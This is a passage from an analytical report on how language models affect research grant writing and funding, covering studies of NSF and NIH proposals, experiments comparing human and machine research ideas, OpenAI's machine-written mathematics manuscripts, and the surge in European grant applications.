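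Qian and colleagues included investigator fixed effects in their regressions, which subtract whatever is constant about each person. The estimate therefore compares an investigator's more heavily assisted proposals with the same person's other proposals, so lasting differences in ability, reputation, style and favourite topics can't produce the result. The regressions also control for the field, the year and the amount of money requested or awarded.

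Comparing awards held by the same investigator reduces the effective sample, because investigators with only one award provide nothing to compare. The results for public awards therefore rest almost entirely on investigators with several. They make up 24% of investigators at NSF and 21% at NIH, and hold about 54% and 42% of the awards, respectively.

Fixed effects also cannot account for differences between one person's projects. An investigator might write an ambitious proposal without a model, then use one to draft a proposal for a safe follow-up study. The second proposal would have a higher α and be more conventional, but only because the investigator chose the tool to suit the project. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and describe their results as correlations.

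### What went with heavier use

Qian and colleagues reported most effects as the difference between an abstract at the 25th percentile of α and one at the 75th. Their coefficients imply that this gap is a little over a quarter of the sentences for NSF awards and about a sixth for NIH awards.

| Outcome | NSF | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness of awards | About 5 percentile points lower | About 4 percentile points lower |
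| Chance that a proposal wins funding | No significant link | About 4 percentage points higher |
| Papers from an award so far | No significant link | About 5% more |
| Papers among the 5% most cited in their field and year | No significant link | No significant link |

The link with distinctiveness is the most solid result. It appears in all four datasets, among both submitted and awarded proposals, and with or without the investigator fixed effects. But the link is small, since a fall of 5 points would move a proposal only from 50th to 55th place among 100 ranked by distinctiveness. In each dataset, α and grant size together explain less than 3% of the variation in distinctiveness.

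The gain in NIH funding would matter more to applicants. At NIH's 2024 success rate of 18.5%, a gain of 4 percentage points would raise a typical applicant's chance of funding by about a fifth. But this result is less robust, because it depends on including investigator fixed effects in the regression. Without them, moving α from 0 to 1 raises the chance of funding by 0.06, with a standard error of 0.06, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. With them, the increase is 0.19, with a standard error of 0.05.

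A reasonable explanation for the change is that people who generally do worse at NIH may also use models more, in which case a comparison between people would hide a benefit that appears within each person's own record. The larger figure is probably somewhat less certain than reported, though. The regression counts a proposal once for each of its investigators and fields, which turns 1,783 decided NIH proposals into 5,632 observations. The researchers checked that counting each proposal under a single field made no difference, but they grouped the errors by investigator, which does not account for co-applicants sharing a single decision.

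Qian and colleagues conclude that the link between model use and funding depends on the agency, but the evidence for a difference is weak. They had only 816 decided NSF proposals, and the NSF estimate of 0.02 has a standard error of 0.09. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.16 to 0.21, which includes the NIH estimate. If the two samples are independent, the difference between the estimates is about 1.6 times its standard error, below the usual threshold of 2, so the link may well be at least as strong at NSF as at NIH.

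The contrast in the number of papers is much clearer and holds even within biomedical and clinical research, which both agencies fund. In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026), Qian says the team can only speculate about why NIH differs. One suggestion is that NIH reviewers favour incremental projects that are sure to produce papers, and that models help applicants fit that template. Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* (2026) mentions two more, that NIH values strong preliminary results and that NSF projects may take longer to produce papers. If investigators use models only for their safer projects, that could also explain why those proposals win more often and lead to more papers, even without any help from the models.

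The output figures cover only awards that started in 2023 or 2024, so the researchers could count papers for just one or two years. Among NIH grants that started in 2011, only about a third had produced half of their eventual papers within two years. Some early papers probably also report work that began before the grant. The result for highly cited papers is even less informative, because such papers are rare and citations take time. At NIH the estimate for the top 5% was positive but not statistically significant, so later data may show that heavier use is associated with more of these papers too.

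Better abstracts would not let NIH fund more projects. If the NIH advantage is real, it would therefore mostly disappear once every applicant used a model, but any shift of proposals towards the centre would remain.

### Ideas or only wording?

Models might make proposals look alike simply by giving them the same vocabulary. SPECTER2 could then place two abstracts close together because both contain the words "comprehensive" and "innovative", even if the projects had little in common.

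Qian and colleagues tested whether a model's vocabulary alone makes a proposal look conventional, using the abstracts they had used to build the detector. GPT-3.5 had rewritten these 2021 abstracts from bullet points, which changed the wording greatly but kept the scientific content. The researchers measured how far the originals and the rewritten versions were from the 2020 awards. At both agencies, the average distance was almost identical for the two versions, which is good evidence that vocabulary alone does not have this effect. The difference between heavily and lightly assisted proposals more likely lies in what they propose to do.

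This does not show that the model supplied the ideas. In the test, GPT-3.5 worked from a finished abstract, with instructions to preserve its content. An applicant at an earlier stage might ask a model which aims to include or how to make a project sound feasible, and then drop the most unusual part. Models tend to repeat themselves when they generate research ideas in bulk, so using them this way could plausibly make proposals more alike. But the same pattern would appear if applicants chose conventional projects themselves and then asked a model to write them up.

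The researchers also measured how far each proposal was from the same investigator's other proposals to that agency from the previous two years. This distance did not vary significantly with α, which limits how large the change in ideas can be. Scientists who used models more heavily seem to have stayed in their own areas and proposed something slightly nearer to the mainstream, rather than abandoning their usual subjects for fashionable ones.

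The study's appendix leaves out a useful check of whether α also predicts low distinctiveness in abstracts from 2021 and 2022. Some people often wrote "crucial" and "comprehensive" before 2022, perhaps more often when describing a conventional project. If α did predict low distinctiveness in those earlier abstracts, part of the result would reflect an old link between style and subject, unrelated to language models. The rewriting test does not settle this, because it shows only what happens when a model changes the words and leaves the subject alone.

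### An old model as the yardstick

Using GPT-3.5 as the reference for machine text also affects the results. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that two earlier studies used different prompts and reference models on the same computer-science abstracts, and estimated the share of model-assisted text at 35% and 18%.

Qian and colleagues repeated their analysis with three other reference models. The new values of α correlated strongly with the old ones, and most of the results were similar. But when they used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the link with distinctiveness was no longer significant in any of the datasets. They suggest that Gemini is a poor match for text from 2023, when most researchers who used a model used ChatGPT. This is plausible for the early proposals. But few applicants can still have been using GPT-3.5 by 2025, so the main analysis, which used it as the reference model,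 has the same problem with the latest proposals.

Abstracts are also an imperfect guide to whole applications. In biomedical papers from December 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of language model use in 67% of abstract passages of about 255 words, but in only 32% of methods passages of that length. If applications follow the same pattern, abstracts will overstate how much a model contributed to the research plan, the part reviewers examine most closely for feasibility. The data also do not capture uses that leave no trace in the text, such as asking a model to criticize a draft.

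The findings on funding come from two large research universities, which probably have more experienced applicants and more grant-writing staff than most institutions. The effect elsewhere could be larger, if a model gives applicants help they otherwise lack, or smaller, if reviewers trust those applicants less, and data from two universities cannot show which.

### Marker words at three funders

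*LLM Signals in Funded Grants* (Naser, 2026) used a simpler method on a larger and more recent collection. It took 221,425 abstracts of grants awarded by NSF, NIH and UKRI from late 2017 to mid-2026 and counted 68 words and phrases that earlier studies had linked to language models.

| Funder | Abstracts | Markers per 100,000 words before ChatGPT | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 96,020 | 274.7 | 417.1 | +52% |
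| NIH | 80,496 | 266.6 | 339.3 | +27% |
| UKRI | 44,909 | 224.1 | 344.3 | +54% |

In a 250-word abstract, the NSF figures amount to a rise from about 0.7 marker words to 1.0. The change is obvious across thousands of abstracts but too small to help judge a single one. Abstracts and sentences stayed about the same length, so longer writing does not explain the rise. It was steepest in computing, technology and other applied areas, and smallest in the geosciences, the social sciences and the humanities.

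Naser also estimated how many abstracts had more markers than almost any had before ChatGPT, and found an excess of 4% to 8% at NSF, 1% to 4% at NIH and 3% to 7% at UKRI. These are minimum figures for substantial use, and the true shares could be many times higher. For example, Holzwarth and colleagues found that the word "these" appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, while the trend before ChatGPT predicted 33%. Even if every model-assisted abstract contained the word, at least (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 25%, of abstracts must have been model-assisted. When they combined many such words, the estimate rose to 68%.

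By 2026 the marker rates at NSF and UKRI had dropped well below their peaks of 2024 and 2025, while the rate at NIH was still climbing. Naser lists several possible causes for the drop besides reduced use of language models. Newer models may use the old markers less, and writers may have learned to delete them. The mix of subjects may have changed, agencies may edit abstracts differently, and records for the latest months may be incomplete.

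Evidence from published papers supports the first two. Bekkerman and colleagues found 71 words, including "delve", "realm" and "intricate", that became more common after 2022 and then less common, with "delve" dropping sharply in 2025. Another 796 words became more common but did not follow this pattern. A fixed word list with many early markers could therefore show a decline while model use kept growing. Holzwarth and colleagues found that use in biomedical papers did keep growing throughout 2025.

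But newer models and more cautious writers should have lowered the rate at NIH too. NIH applicants may be slower to change their habits, or the gap between writing and award may be longer there. Fear of detection under the NIH originality rule would have produced the opposite pattern, though few awards in the data can come from applications made after the rule took effect. For now, the fall at the other two funders is weak evidence of how many applicants use models.

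Naser's figures confirm that wording typical of language models is common in funded grants on both sides of the Atlantic. The figures don't cover rejected proposals or measure content, so they can't show whether the wording helped applicants win funding or whether their ideas became more alike.

### Individual gains and collective narrowing

At NIH, individuals seem to gain while proposals move towards the centre, which resembles a finding about science as a whole. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. The researchers trained a language model to recognize, from titles and abstracts, papers that used AI in the research itself. It identified about 311,000, or 0.75%.

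Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. Hao and colleagues measured the breadth of a batch of papers by placing them in the same kind of embedding space as the grant study and calculating the diameter of the area they covered. Batches of AI papers were 4.63% narrower by this measure than batches of other papers. Later papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many researchers work around a popular result without building on each other's work.

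The narrowing that Hao and colleagues found probably has a different cause from anything in grant writing. Most of the period they studied came before ChatGPT, and the AI was mainly machine learning for analysing data. They found that AI research clusters where data are plentiful, which would narrow its range even if scientists wrote every word themselves. They also could not establish that AI caused either the career gains or the narrowing.

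By contrast, Kusumegi and colleagues found that scientists who adopted language models cited more varied earlier work, including more books and more recent, less-cited documents. *Does artificial intelligence advance science?* (2026) links AI use in research to higher novelty and more citations. These results weigh against the view that AI makes each piece of work more derivative. They are still compatible with research narrowing overall, because each scientist can read more widely and combine ideas in ways that are new to the field while many others arrive at the same combinations.

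The smaller effect in the grant study is also more worrying than its size suggests, because grants come from a fixed budget. If a more conventional proposal wins because a model helped to write it, another project loses funding. Adding a cluster of AI papers to the literature, by contrast, does not narrow what the other papers cover unless scientists stop writing those other papers.

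## Machine-written research ideas, judged before and after they are carried out

The NSF and NIH data show which proposals won funding, and that heavier use of language models was associated with slightly less distinctive proposals. They can't show whether the panels chose well. Finding that out requires carrying out both the ideas that reviewers liked and the ones they didn't. A Stanford group did this in two linked experiments, using ideas from researchers and from a 2024 language model. Reviewers preferred the model's ideas when they judged the written ideas, but this preference disappeared once other researchers had carried them out.

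### Ratings on paper

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. Forty-nine of them wrote one idea each, 79 reviewed ideas, and 24 did both. Writers had ten days and earned $300, plus $1,000 if their idea was among the five best rated. All the ideas were about prompting, which means changing a model's instructions to get better answers. Such projects need little computing power, so other people could realistically carry them out later.

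The machine ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from mid-2024. A program built around it looked up related papers, generated thousands of short ideas on each topic, discarded near-duplicates and ranked the remaining proposals by comparing them in pairs.

The researchers tried to make the two kinds of proposal differ only in their ideas. The program supplied an idea on the same topic as each human one. Both the people and the program filled in the same template, which asked for a motivation, a method, a step-by-step experiment plan and a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style, and Si checked by hand that the human ones had kept their content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the rewritten human proposals from the program's were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

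Reviewers gave the machine ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, against 4.84 for the human ideas. This advantage held up in three statistical analyses. The machine ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility (6.34 against 6.61) and slightly higher overall (4.85 against 4.68), but neither difference was significant. When Si picked the best machine ideas by hand instead of using the program's ranking, their overall score rose to 5.34.

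The human writers probably did not submit their best ideas. Thirty-seven of the 49 came up with theirs on the spot, and on average they placed it in about the top 43% of their own past ideas. The reviewers also agreed very little with each other. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves and checked whether both halves put the idea in the same group, top or bottom. The halves agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The same measure gave 72% for papers submitted to ICLR 2024, which, unlike the ideas, report results.

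Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but hardly at all with their scores for feasibility (0.10). So an exciting idea could score very well overall even if it probably wouldn't work.

### Four thousand ideas, two hundred of them distinct

The program generated 4,000 short ideas on each topic, but only about 200 of them were not duplicates. Si and colleagues counted an idea as a duplicate if its embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that of any earlier idea. The instructions included the titles of earlier ideas and told the model not to repeat them, yet new batches contained fewer and fewer new ideas, until the total number of distinct ideas hardly grew.

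Applicants who take their ideas from the same model could therefore propose the same idea quite often. If 20 of them each drew one idea at random from the same 200, there would be a 63% chance that at least two got the same one. The chance would be higher if the model produced some ideas more often than others, and lower if applicants gave it their own data and hunches to work from, as many surely do.

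### After a hundred hours of work

In the second experiment, reported in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the first. Each researcher named the topics they could work on and was given a random idea on one of those topics, without learning whether a person or a model had thought of it. Nineteen got human ideas and 24 got machine ideas. They could change details of the experiments but not the method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and submitted their code with a four-page paper. Then 58 reviewers, who also did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the results.

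| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Machine ideas, before | Machine ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the machine ideas fell significantly further than those for the human ideas on all four measures. They also ended up lower on all four, but with only 43 projects these final differences were not significant. The experiment therefore shows that reviewers had overrated the machine ideas, but not whether those ideas were worse than the human ones. Neither group did well. A 4 on the reviewers' scale meant rejection from a major conference.

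Poor execution is unlikely to explain why the AI ideas' scores fell. Reviewers rated the code equally good in both groups, and the projects about equally faithful to the original ideas. Researchers spent longer on the human ideas (113 hours against 94), which may have helped those ideas a little. Working on somebody else's idea can't explain the fall either, because researchers did that in both groups, and the human ideas kept their scores on everything but the overall rating.

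Chance probably explains some of the fall in the machine ideas' scores. The machine ideas that people carried out had scored 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with an average of about 5.5 for all machine ideas in the first experiment. The human ideas that were carried out had scored 4.83, slightly below the average of 5.10 for all human ideas. When ratings are this noisy, unusually high scores tend to drop at the next rating and unusually low ones tend to rise. The machine ideas fell 1.8 points more than the human ideas on effectiveness, and this effect could explain at most about 0.8 points of that difference. It could explain hardly any of the difference on novelty.

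A more interesting reason, according to Si and colleagues, is that reviewers tend to assume a proposed method will work. One wrote "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough" but then admitted that the method might do nothing. Once they had results, reviewers considered whether the method beat simpler ones, and noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that hardly anyone had mentioned before. One reviewer had been impressed by a machine-written idea that included an analysis with native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, to save time and money, and a reviewer marked the project down for it. Researchers dropped a human evaluation in this way from six machine-written ideas, but excluding those ideas did not change the conclusions.

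The most worrying result for grant panels is that the scores ideas received before they were carried out barely predicted the scores they received afterwards. The correlation between the two overall scores was −0.09 for machine ideas and 0.16 for human ones. The samples were small enough that the experiment could have missed a moderate link, but it gives no sign that experts could pick out the good proposals of either kind.

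### Tests with later models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so these results describe the models of 2024. The closest study to a repeat with newer models is *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026). They gave six models the literature of four computing fields up to the end of 2025 and had them write proposals to compare with papers people published in those fields in 2026. Eleven reviewers then scored 96 of the proposals and 96 of the papers without being told which was which.

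This time the machine proposals scored lower than the human papers, by only 4 points out of 100 on presentation but by 12 on feasibility and 20 on expected success. Proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored higher than the human papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, but still lower on feasibility and expected success. So these reviewers distinguished between a proposal that reads well and one that is likely to work, which the reviewers of 2024 mostly had not done.

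The 2024 and 2026 results are not directly comparable, so they don't show that models have got worse or reviewers much better. The human ideas in 2024 were ones people had come up with in ten days, whereas those in 2026 came from published papers, whose authors had presumably dropped the ideas that failed. The 2026 reviewers also took 86% of the machine proposals for AI work, against 39% of the human papers, and that suspicion may have affected their scores. Most of the six models were small or cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5. Zhong and colleagues did not carry out the proposals, so the scores for success are forecasts, and such forecasts failed in the Stanford experiments.

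Repetition is still a problem, though it now looks easier to reduce. Zhong and colleagues measured how much of a proposal (its problem, motivation, approach and plan, for example) had no match among similar proposals from the same model. In the field of machine-learning systems, human papers scored 85%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 17% when it could choose any subject in the field and 53% when each proposal had an assigned topic and the model could consult earlier proposals. K2 Horizon, a larger model, went from 49% to 85% with the same help. But neither more variety nor writing up to 17 times as many proposals brought them much closer to what researchers went on to do.

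When a person supplies the idea and a model only plans the work, human reviewers seem to see little difference in quality between the model's plan and a person's. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues took eight project ideas from physicists and had one researcher and three mid-2025 models each write a one-page plan for every idea. Four senior physicists gave the human plans an average of 3.52 out of 5 and the machine plans 3.51. Two newer models, acting as reviewers, scored the machine plans almost a point higher than the human ones. Expert judges were also evenly split in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), which compared proposals from a specially trained model with proposals reconstructed from published papers. The model won 25 comparisons,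 lost 25 and tied 10, and the three judges of each pair were rarely unanimous.

### Proofs, which anyone can check

Mathematics gives the strongest evidence that machine-produced research can be both right and important. In May 2026 OpenAI published a model's disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presented ten results, each solving a long-standing problem or making substantial progress on one.

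On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three of them a day later (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had broken an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, some to repair a proof and some only to clarify an assumption or update a citation. The withdrawn manuscripts made up 0.4% of the total, but one day is little time to find mistakes in that much mathematics.

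The model had failed far more often than this suggests. OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. That is an excellent result in mathematics, where a proof contains everything a reader needs to judge whether it is correct. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* explains that many of these proofs also come in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step. The failures used some of OpenAI's computing time but did not burden other mathematicians. Mathematicians had been asking many of the questions for years, so nobody had to guess whether the answers would matter.

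A proposal has no such check, and the only sure way to test it is to do the work. At 103 hours each, testing 4,000 prompting ideas would take 412,000 hours, or more than 200 years for one person working full time. Most laboratory projects take far more than 103 hours each, so a 9% success rate would be unsustainable there unless reviewers could identify the successful ideas beforehand, which the Stanford reviewers could not do.

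NIH judges work by where it came from when it refuses applications that AI "substantially developed". The same rule in mathematics would reject all 722 manuscripts to exclude the three that OpenAI withdrew and any others that turn out to be wrong, and it would still let through a false proof by a person. Checking the proofs removes only the bad ones, whoever or whatever wrote them.

Some mathematicians object to the release for reasons other than errors. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026), in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议*, quotes an association of professional mathematicians that called the release a display of power, said nobody had asked for the work, and urged colleagues to stop cooperating with OpenAI. The association wants mathematics to be about human understanding, and a correct proof that no person has understood does little for that. Seven hundred papers at once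 are also a lot to read, even for people who trust the computer verification. But a journal or conference could address both complaints by limiting submissions and requiring a person to explain each result, as the theory conference STOC has done for 2027. The mathematician Fournier-Facio, in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026), wants OpenAI held to the same academic standards as everyone else. That demand is about conduct and applies whether a person or a machine found the proof.

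Funders have a better case for asking whether an idea came from a person or a machine, since they depend on the applicant to carry out the work. But an idea's origin is weak evidence of its quality. Based on the averages and spread of the overall scores after execution, a randomly chosen review of a machine idea would be more favourable than a randomly chosen review of a human idea about 39% of the time. A funder that rejected every machine idea on grounds of quality would lose many that were better than the human ideas it kept.

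## The rise in applications to European funders

The ERC received 7,710 applications for its 2027 Starting Grants, which typically give an early-career researcher €1.5 million over five years. That is 60% more than the 4,807 it received a year earlier, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026). The budget also fell, from €705 million to €594 million. Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026) puts the number of awards at 373, down from 421. The success rate would therefore drop from 8.8% to about 4.8%.

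Most of this drop in the success rate comes from the extra applications. If the ERC had received 4,807 applications again, its 373 awards would have meant a success rate of 7.8%. At NIH, by contrast, the success rate fell mainly because the agency made fewer awards.

The ERC's first call, in 2007, had a lower success rate than the one now expected, although Daily Baltic calls the expected rate the lowest since the programme began. The ERC rejected 97% of applicants that year, as Fleck complained at the time in *Grant contest proves an ill-conceived lottery*, and notified 8,608 of them in a single month. A large new source of funding was enough to attract these applicants, who all wrote their proposals without a language model.

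### A wider window

For its 2027 call, the ERC opened eligibility to anyone up to ten years past the PhD. Applicants previously had to be between two and seven years past it. The ERC says it made the change because researchers become independent at different stages in different countries and disciplines (ERC, 2026).

The wider eligibility window could explain all of the growth beyond the existing trend. ERC's *Starting Grants 2026 applications* (2025) records that applications rose by 13% and then 22% in the two previous calls. Another 22% rise would have brought the total to about 5,880, some 1,830 fewer than the actual number. The new window covers ten years of PhD graduates instead of five. If graduates from the original five years submitted 5,880 applications, those from the five added years could account for the rest by applying at about a third of that rate. Some of the increase is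 probably temporary, because people who had passed the old limit became eligible again all at once.

Any effect of AI is therefore easier to look for in schemes whose rules stayed the same. The table shows the latest call for each main ERC scheme and for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships, which pay researchers to work abroad.

| Scheme | Applications | Change in one year | Change in two years |
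|---|---|---|---|
| ERC Starting Grants, 2027 | 7,710 | +60% | +96% |
| ERC Consolidator Grants (mid-career), 2026 | 3,060 | Slightly down | +32% |
| ERC Advanced Grants (established researchers), 2026 | 3,458 | +4% | +37% |
| ERC Synergy Grants (small groups), 2026 | 957 | +34% | +74% |
| Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships, 2026 | 21,627 | +27% | +109% |

The ERC's Consolidator and Advanced Grants both drew about a third more applications in 2026 than in 2024, but almost all of the increase came in 2025. Language models kept improving in 2026, so if they were the main cause, applications should have kept rising. But the ERC's reapplication rules may hide part of the effect, because many unsuccessful applicants from 2025 could not reapply in 2026.

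Applications also jumped before ChatGPT. Applications for Advanced Grants rose 42% in the 2020 round, to 2,678, and the success rate fell to 8%, according to Research Professional News' *Lowest-ever success rates for Advanced Grants “very problematic” for EU’s flagship funder*. By 2024, applications had fallen to 2,534.

### Applicants from abroad and cuts at home

The EU has been advertising its grants to researchers abroad, especially since the United States cut science funding and tightened immigration. Under the Choose Europe initiative, researchers who move to Europe with an ERC Starting Grant can request up to €2 million extra. Science|Business' *Success rates for Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions are set to dip below 10%* gives this campaign as the likely reason for the record number of fellowship applications in 2025, but notes that nobody can be sure.

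The fellowship figures partly support this. The European Commission's *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2025 receives record number of 17,066 proposals* (2025) reports that applications rose from 10,360 in 2024 to 17,066 in 2025, with a steeper rise from outside the EU than in earlier calls. About half of the 2025 applicants lived outside the EU. But the other half, about 8,500 people, lived in the EU, so applications from inside the EU rose too, unless they made up more than 82% of the 2024 total.

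US-based applicants account for little of the rise in ERC applications. The ERC counted 169 of them for the 2026 Starting Grants, up from 116. That increase of 53 is 6% of the year's total increase of 879 applications.

Shrinking national budgets may matter more than generative AI. In The Transmitter's *Scientists push back against stricter European Research Council grant application rules*, Carlos Ribeiro, a neuroscientist in Lisbon, says that a lot of funding has disappeared, especially at the national level. Researchers who lose a national grant have good reason to apply to the ERC, with or without a chatbot. In Britain, UKRI has halved the number of grants it awards in seven years, while applications have risen by more than 80%, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. Together these changes cut an applicant's chances of success by more than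 70%, whereas the rise in applications alone would have cut them by about 44%.

Rejected proposals also add to the totals when applicants resubmit them. The European Commission's *MSCA awards €404.3 million to postdoctoral researchers* (2026) reports that the fellowship scheme evaluated 16,836 proposals in 2025 and funded 1,610. That left over 15,000 people with a finished proposal, and reusing one takes far less work than starting again.

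### Twelve funders compared

The broadest evidence that AI is behind the rise comes from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which studies how funders work. Geraint Rees of University College London and James Wilsdon, RoRI's director, collected application numbers from 12 funders. RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that applications rose by 17% between 2022 and 2024, and by 57% between 2022 and 2025. The increases ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships.

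Wilsdon thinks generative AI probably accounts for a significant part of the increases, because they began soon after the launch of ChatGPT. But the timing is only weak evidence, because the total grew by about 8% a year in the first two years, slightly less than UKRI's average of about 9% over a seven-year period that began well before ChatGPT. The total then grew by about 34% in 2025. Applicants may have taken that long to adopt the tools, or the tools may not have been useful enough before then. However, the American cuts and the Choose Europe campaign also came in 2025 and may have contributed to the increase.

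The differences between funders also suggest that local causes explain much of the rise. Applications to the British Academy rose by only 14%, although its applicants can use the same chatbots as everyone else. If AI had increased applications equally everywhere, it could hardly account for a rise of much more than 14% at any funder, unless something else was holding the British Academy's numbers down. But its applicants work in the humanities and social sciences, where Naser found the smallest increases in words typical of language models, so the effect may well be larger in other fields. Rees and Wilsdon wrote in *Nature* that it is "not yet possible to pinpoint exactly" whether AI use is linked to application volumes, as quoted in Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’*.

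Their larger concern is AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. An agent could read a researcher's papers, the funder's criteria and past winning proposals, then write and submit an application. "The marginal cost of producing an application falls to zero," Rees said in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (2026).

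The effect of agents on a funder would depend on its rules. The ERC accepts only one proposal per person in each annual programme, so it cannot receive 40 applications from one person, as NIH says it did from some investigators before it introduced a cap. Agents could increase applications to the ERC only by bringing in eligible people who would not otherwise have bothered to apply, a group that may be large but is limited.

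Wilsdon said in June 2026 that early figures for the year showed applications growing faster. European counts published since then are mixed. Growth in Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowship applications slowed from 65% to 27%, though the total of 21,627 was the highest for any call in the 40 years of EU research programmes, according to the European Commission's *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2026 receives record number of 21,627 applications* (2026). MSCA-GLOPOL's *European Commission Announces Submission Figures for MSCA Doctoral Networks 2026 Call* (2026) reports that a related scheme, which funds doctoral training networks, received a record 1,939 proposals in November, up 20%.

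### How to isolate AI's share

ERC president Maria Leptin has said that language models help applicants write and format proposals much faster. She has also warned of a mass of similar, empty content. The ERC cannot tell how much of the new text is AI-generated. Even if it could, it would not know how many applications exist because of AI, since many people who use a model would have applied anyway.

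*LLM-assisted proposal writing in competitive R&D funding* (2026), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers every application by a firm to Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. It finds text modified by language models in around 40% of recent abstracts. AI could have raised the number of applications by anything from zero, if all the firms that used a model would have applied without one, to two-thirds, if none of them would have and only 60 of every 100 applications would have existed.

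The ERC has some of the data needed to narrow down the causes of the rise. It knows when its applicants got their PhDs, so it could remove the effect of the new rule by counting only those within the old window of two to seven years. It could then separate newcomers from people reapplying, and applicants in countries that cut their research budgets from those in countries that did not. In *On the pressures facing the evaluation of ERC grant proposals* (May 2026), the Association of ERC Grantees asked the ERC to share whatever it had found about the causes.

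The remaining growth would still not all be due to AI. A better test would compare fields or countries where researchers adopted language models early with those where they adopted them late. It would use several years of figures from before 2022 to check that applications from both groups had been growing at the same pace. Researchers would have to measure adoption separately from the applications, perhaps with a survey. Otherwise they would risk the error that Renault and colleagues found in the preprint study, where people who wrote more were more likely to be counted as users.

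A funder could get even cleaner evidence from an experiment that offered a writing tool to a random half of the eligible researchers at some universities and counted how many in each half applied. Many in the half not offered the tool would already use a chatbot, so the experiment would measure only the effect of a better tool, which is close to what funders want to know about agents.

### When scores bunch together

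A rise in applications does more harm when panels can't distinguish between proposals. *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, a preprint about the Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships, argues that this is increasingly the case. About 20% of proposals used to score below the scheme's quality threshold of 70%, and now only about 5% do. The preprint calls this score compression and links it to the spread of language models, which make weak proposals look like strong ones.

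When scores are bunched together, the funding line becomes arbitrary because small scoring errors can decide which proposals win. Suppose two proposals compete for one grant, one deserving 95 points and the other 90, and each panel score carries a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The better proposal wins 88% of the time. If the two deserve 95 and 94, the better one wins only 59% of the time with the same scoring error.

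When proposals become more alike, panels need many more reviews to tell them apart as reliably. Suppose a single review has a reliability of 0.25 and the average of three has a reliability of 0.50. If the real differences between proposals shrink by half while reviewers' errors stay the same, the reliability of one review drops to about 0.08, and the panel needs 12 reviews per proposal instead of three to get back to 0.50.

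If applications have become more alike only because the writing has improved, good and bad projects are receiving similar scores, and science could lose a lot when funders choose the wrong ones. The loss would be very small if the projects themselves are now about equally good. The preprint favours the first explanation and suggests lotteries, among other methods, as a way to choose.

The fall from 20% to 5% describes only the bottom of the ranking, so it does not settle the matter. Fewer than one in ten proposals won a fellowship in 2025, so a proposal whose score rose from 65% to 80% would almost certainly have been rejected either way. The number of proposals within about a point of the funding line would be much more informative. Rees makes the more relevant claim that the weakest proposals have improved while the best have not, which would leave proposals closer together near the top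 as well.

Scores may also have risen for reasons other than language models. In 2025 the Commission introduced a new report format in which experts assess every aspect of each criterion, and experts also had 65% more proposals to assess that year. Either change could have made them more reluctant to give very low marks. Scoring old and new proposals under the same procedure would show whether the proposals or the marking had changed.

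### The fight over reapplying

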